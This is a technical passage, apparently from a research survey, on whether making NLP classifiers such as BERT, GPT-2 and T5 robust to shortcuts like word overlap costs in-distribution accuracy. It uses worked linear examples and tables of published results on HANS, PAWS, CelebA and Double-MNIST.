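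Biased labels have the same effect. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found the text "username is gay" labelled as toxic in a dataset of Wikipedia comments. They conclude that hiding such identity terms from a model inevitably lowers its accuracy on this dataset. When labels are biased in this way, a model can improve at the task and still score lower on the test set.

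Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes the noisy case with a simple linear model. A core feature points to the correct label with probability $p$, and each shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$, independently of the others once the label is fixed. If $p$ is below 1, the shortcuts carry extra information, and robustness has an in-distribution price. The best classifier adds up the evidence for one of the two labels:

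$$\text{score} = \pm\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\pm\; \sum_j \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

Each sign is positive if the feature points to that label and negative if it points to the other.

However, extra information does not always improve accuracy. Suppose the core feature is right 95% of the time and a single shortcut 90% of the time. They contribute 2.94 and 2.20 to the score, so when they disagree, the prediction always follows the core feature. Ignoring the shortcut therefore leaves accuracy at 95% and changes only the model's confidence.

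With two such shortcuts, the combined contribution is 4.39, enough to outvote the core feature when both disagree with it. The classifier is then right if the core feature is right and at least one shortcut agrees with it, or if the core feature is wrong and both shortcuts are right:

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.81 = 0.981$$

Ignoring both shortcuts would now lower in-distribution accuracy by 3.1 points. But the model would correctly classify the examples where both shortcuts mislead and the core feature is right. The best in-distribution classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

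Real sentence pairs vary in how clear they are, so even a weak shortcut can determine the predicted label for pairs close to the boundary, such as the one with a 0.6 probability of entailment. The unavoidable part of the cost therefore depends both on how many such pairs a dataset contains and on how well the shortcut predicts the labels.

### When the model reads imperfectly

A shortcut may help BERT even where the meaning of the text determines the label, because BERT does not always capture that meaning. Earlier researchers had suggested that removing a shortcut lowers accuracy because the remaining features are too noisy or because the removal damages them. Khani and Liang show that accuracy can fall even without either problem.

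In their smallest example, two features determine a number exactly, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the shortcut is another combination of the same features, $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the analysis assumes that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the shortcut, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and ignores $z_2$. With the shortcut, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which halves the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Because $s$ contains $z_2$, the second model's prediction is equivalent to

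$$\hat{y} = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

This is closer to the truth than ignoring $z_2$ if α is 1.5, but further away if α is −1.5. The training example contained no information about $z_2$, so relying on the shortcut amounts to a guess that may or may not suit the test data.

Khani and Liang found small losses of this kind in neural networks. Each Double-MNIST image shows two handwritten digits, which match in 90% of images, and the task is to name the left one. A network trained on 1,000 labelled images scored 92.7% when it also received the right digit's label as an input, and 92.1% without it. On CelebA photographs, where the task was to recognize lipstick, removing an input that showed whether the person wore earrings lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. The gap on Double-MNIST shrank as the number of training images grew, so Premise 2 can be true of a model trained on little data and hold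 less well as the training data increases.

An imperfect model can also rely on a shortcut that reduces its in-distribution accuracy. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 features. One feature was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and its values were ten times as large. The remaining 298 features were random noise. The classifier reached 100% on the training data, but on new examples it scored about 90% where the shortcut was right and 30% where it was wrong. On data like the training data, this gives an accuracy of

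$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$$

A classifier that used only the perfect feature would score 100%, so giving up the shortcut would gain 16 points.

Puli and colleagues trace the mistake to gradient training with cross-entropy. When several linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly, this training approaches the classifier that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of the boundary. The shortcut needs only a small weight because its values are large, and the classifier can memorize the few exceptions using the noise features. They prove that this happens when the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and the noise features are numerous enough, even with fewer features than training examples.

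They also prove that, in the same setting, any classifier with an equal margin on every example uses only the perfect feature. This may help explain why self-distillation without scaling gained 3.3 points on HANS. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, whereas a teacher's soft target limits that confidence. A teacher that was equally confident on every example would set the same limit for all of them. This connection is speculative because BERT is far from a linear classifier and MNLI has no perfect feature.

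### Larger and generative models

If better comprehension makes shortcuts less useful, stronger models should score higher on challenge sets after ordinary training and gain less from debiasing. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares ordinary training with its own method, InterpoLL, on models with up to 3 billion parameters, including the generative models GPT-2 and T5.

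InterpoLL uses a small model to divide the training data into examples it gets right, which probably fit a shortcut, and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model processes an example from the first group, the method mixes its internal vector with that of a random example from the second group that has the same label:

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\, f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model that turns text into a vector, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The example keeps its original label and full weight, but the shortcut makes up a smaller part of its vector.

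| Model | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, InterpoLL | PAWS, ordinary training | PAWS, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.4 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| BERT-large | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 61.2 | 67.8 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8 | 77.4 | 47.5 | 59.6 |
| T5-large | 77.8 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| T5-3B | 78.9 | 84.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |

Larger models of the same family did better on both sets. InterpoLL's gain on HANS was 13.2 points for BERT-base but 4.4 for BERT-large, which fits the idea that stronger models depend less on the shortcut. But the gain did not keep shrinking with size, since T5-3B gained 5.6 points on HANS and 13.9 on PAWS, where it still scored below what always answering "non-duplicate" would score. Factors other than size also matter, since GPT-2 medium and BERT-large have about the same number of parameters but differ by more than 12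 points on HANS.

This comparison covers only challenge sets, so it doesn't show whether the in-distribution cost also shrinks in larger models. It is also weak evidence about the generative models of 2026, which are far larger than T5-3B. People often use such models without fine-tuning them on a single dataset like MNLI, which leaves no single training distribution on which to measure the cost.

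### Detecting a shortcut without being misled by it

Premise 3 can mean that a debiased model no longer represents the shortcut, or that the shortcut no longer leads it to wrong answers. The methods in this literature are designed to prevent the wrong answers, and there is good evidence that most of them do not remove the representation.

Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a probe can extract overlap from a model, using a compression ratio that is higher when extraction is easier. The ratio was 1.9 for BERT before any fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI. It was highest, at 4.8 and 4.9, for two models trained with the debiased focal loss and a small BERT as the biased model. These two models were also the most robust in the comparison, with about 75% accuracy on the HANS non-entailment items with reused words, nearly twice that of ordinary BERT. However, a high ratio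 did not always come with this robustness, since confidence regularization had almost as high a ratio but was much less accurate on these items.

Korakakis and colleagues repeated the probing with their own models. The ratio for overlap was 2.9 after ordinary training, 3.9 with the product of experts and 4.5 with confidence regularization. InterpoLL had the highest HANS accuracy, but its ratio was 2.7, about the same as after ordinary training. A model can therefore become more robust without making the shortcut easier to extract.

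A probe shows what information a vector contains, but not whether the model uses it. In a linear student trained with confidence regularization, however, it is possible to calculate how the shortcut would be used. Take the shortcut and the perfect feature from the experiment by Puli and colleagues, and suppose the teacher gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, which is a score of 2.94 in log-odds. If the biased model gives 0.9 to the label that the shortcut points to, flattening reduces the score to 0.29 where the shortcut is right and to 2.65 where it is wrong. The student fits both targets with

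$$\text{score} = 1.47\,y - 1.18\,z$$

where $y$ is the perfect feature and $z$ the shortcut, each +1 or −1. The student gets every example right, but it does so with a large negative weight on the shortcut. It has learned to be less confident when the shortcut agrees with the answer. This student uses the shortcut constantly and has no in-distribution cost, so premise 3 is false if "use" includes any effect on the output.

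The trade-off is real for pairs whose best answer differs between datasets. For the pair with a 0.6 probability of entailment, the best answer is entailment on MNLI but non-entailment on data where overlap carries no information. A classifier that gives one fixed answer to each input cannot be optimal on both, however well it represents the shortcut.

Honda and colleagues avoid it by postponing the choice until test time. Their model has several classifiers, called experts, on top of a single BERT encoder, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given input:

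$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

A penalty discourages the router from giving similar weights to all the examples in a batch, so that different experts learn to use different features. Training otherwise uses the ordinary loss and does not try to remove shortcuts. On familiar data, the model can use the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. If the shortcuts may have changed, it combines the outputs pessimistically, assuming that any of the features could have stopped predicting the label.

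With this approach, one set of answers no longer has to serve both kinds of data, but someone still has to decide which kind the model is receiving. According to Honda and colleagues, changes in the router's weights can show this. That may work for a collection of inputs, but a single borderline pair looks the same whichever distribution it came from. The approach therefore replaces the trade-off with the problem of detecting a distribution shift.

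### The loss as discarded signal

The argument against an inherent trade-off is that earlier methods lose in-distribution accuracy because they discard training signal from examples that fit a shortcut. Confidence regularization keeps these examples at full weight and loses less accuracy. If the loss were inherent, treating the same examples differently should not change it so much.

Korakakis and colleagues provide a recent test of this argument. They trained BERT-base with several methods, five times each.

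| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 | 90.2 | 33.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 | 89.8 | 52.7 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 56.9 |

Confidence regularization lost less in-distribution performance than the product of experts on all three datasets and did slightly better on all three challenge sets. InterpoLL, which also keeps every example, lost 0.3 to 0.6 points in-distribution and gained far more in robustness. Higher robustness did not require a larger in-distribution loss in these experiments, so a large part of the earlier losses must have depended on the method.

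Some results differ from the original ones. Confidence regularization lost 1.3 points on FEVER here, whereas Utama and colleagues measured a gain of 0.6. On PAWS it gained 18.9 points instead of 5.5, with a smaller loss on QQP. A different bias signal or other training choices could explain these differences, but the paper does not investigate them.

The same paper reports much less favourable results on FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled for abusive language. Ordinary training scored 81.3% on average and 35.6% on the examples that go against the shortcuts. InterpoLL scored 78.8% and 61.2%, confidence regularization 76.3% and 55.9%, and the product of experts 69.5% and 53.1%. Every debiasing method in the comparison lowered the average score by at least 2.5 points. Whether a tweet is abusive is often a matter of judgement, so the shortcuts may carry more real information about the labels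 here than in MNLI. This would fit premise 2, though the experiment does not test it.

The weak point of the discarded-signal argument is that a model may keep its accuracy by keeping the shortcut. An ideal student in confidence regularization makes the same decisions as its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. In-distribution accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that kept the shortcut from one that comprehends better.

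An experiment by Khani and Liang shows both possibilities. They tried to recover the accuracy their networks had lost without the shortcut input by using a network that still received it to label 50,000 unlabelled images. They then trained a new network, without the input, on these labels and the original 1,000. This resembles distillation from a teacher that uses the shortcut.

| Test images | Share of data | With shortcut input | Without it | Without it, self-trained |
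|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 100% | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 100% | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |

Self-training recovered all of the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST. But on images where the two digits differ, it also lost 7.4 of the 10.7 points that the network had gained from removing the shortcut input. The new network still received the right-hand digit as input and seems to have learned the shortcut from its teacher's labels. On CelebA, self-training recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 points mostly without restoring the shortcut, and it kept almost the entire gain on people who wore only earrings.

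An ordinary model can predict a biased example correctly because of the shortcut alone. This is a problem for the claim by Utama and colleagues that a model which improves for the right reasons should still solve the biased examples it solved before. They call these examples unambiguous, meaning that the ordinary model predicts them correctly. On CelebA, the network's accuracy on people with both lipstick and earrings fell from 95.0% to 84.1% when the earring input was removed. The lipstick was still in the photographs, but after 1,000 labelled images the network could not recognize it reliably enough and had relied on the earring input to compensate.

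The claim is therefore a reasonable description of the goal, since a model that reads well enough should get clear examples right with or without a shortcut. It is too strict as a test of whether a model has improved, because a model can stop using a shortcut before it has learned enough to replace it. The test is also too easy to pass, because a model that never stopped using the shortcut would also keep its old correct answers. A fall in accuracy on biased examples shows that the model still lacks some ability, but its gains on other examples may still be real.

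### What challenge sets can decide

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report that the models with the best out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes have lower in-distribution accuracy, and not only in theoretical worst cases. In such cases, researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy would miss the most robust ones. The trade-off therefore occurs among models people can train, but comparing these models cannot rule out a better one, so the finding is not evidence that the trade-off is inherent.

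In question answering, models that rely less on shortcuts can also have higher in-distribution accuracy. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked widely used models trained on SQuAD by how little they relied on five known shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation data into questions the shortcut can solve and questions it cannot, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the second group. They then compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy on different datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

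More accurate models in-distribution also tended to rely less on shortcuts (τ = 0.70). Accuracy on two of the out-of-distribution datasets was a much weaker predictor, with a τ of 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. The top model on Natural Questions or NewsQA could rely 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model. The comparison somewhat favours in-distribution accuracy, because the researchers measured shortcut reliance on the same SQuAD data.

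Some of these datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and found that the TriviaQA and SearchQA models relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the SQuAD model. A model can therefore do well on data from a new source by using the same shortcuts. Yet TriviaQA was among the best datasets for ranking models by robustness, so a dataset's shortcuts do not determine how useful it is for evaluation.

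Challenge sets such as HANS avoid this problem by design, but they are narrow. Korakakis and colleagues also tested models on a separate collection of stress tests for MNLI. Confidence regularization gained 9.5 points on HANS but scored 62.5% on the stress tests, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. The product of experts gained 7.3 points on HANS and lost a point on the stress tests. InterpoLL improved on both, by 13.2 and 3.6 points. A large gain on HANS may therefore show only that a model handles word overlap differently.

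Correcting one shortcut can make a model more dependent on another. Khani and Liang prove this for linear models whose shortcuts overlap in the training data, and they observed it on CelebA, where removing a second shortcut input lowered accuracy on people who wore only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. In Alavi's model, a shortcut that favors the correct answer can help the core feature outweigh one that favors a wrong answer, so removing the helpful shortcut can turn correct answers into errors. The lowest accuracy across all combinations of shortcuts never falls as a method corrects more of them, but accuracy on a particular combination can. A challenge set for a single shortcut could miss such a drop.

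Robustness scores also depend on what researchers know when they choose their settings. Puli and colleagues trained models on CelebA, choosing the settings first with validation labels that revealed the shortcut and then by average accuracy across the classes. Just Train Twice, a reweighting method that emphasizes the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model, scored 75.2% on the worst group of examples in the first case and 53.3% in the second. Ordinary training fell from 72.8% to 57.5%. Their own method, which penalizes large margins, was less sensitive, with one version falling from 82.8% to 74.2%. These are averages of only two runs, but the differences are large. The usual tuning on a challenge set can therefore make a method look more robust than it would be against an unknown shortcut.

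Splitting the in-distribution data, as Štefánik and colleagues did, usefully supplements challenge sets because it shows where a debiased model loses accuracy while keeping the source of the examples the same. But it cannot separate reliance on a shortcut from difficulty. Questions that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder for people, and a model that ignored the shortcut completely could still do worse on them.
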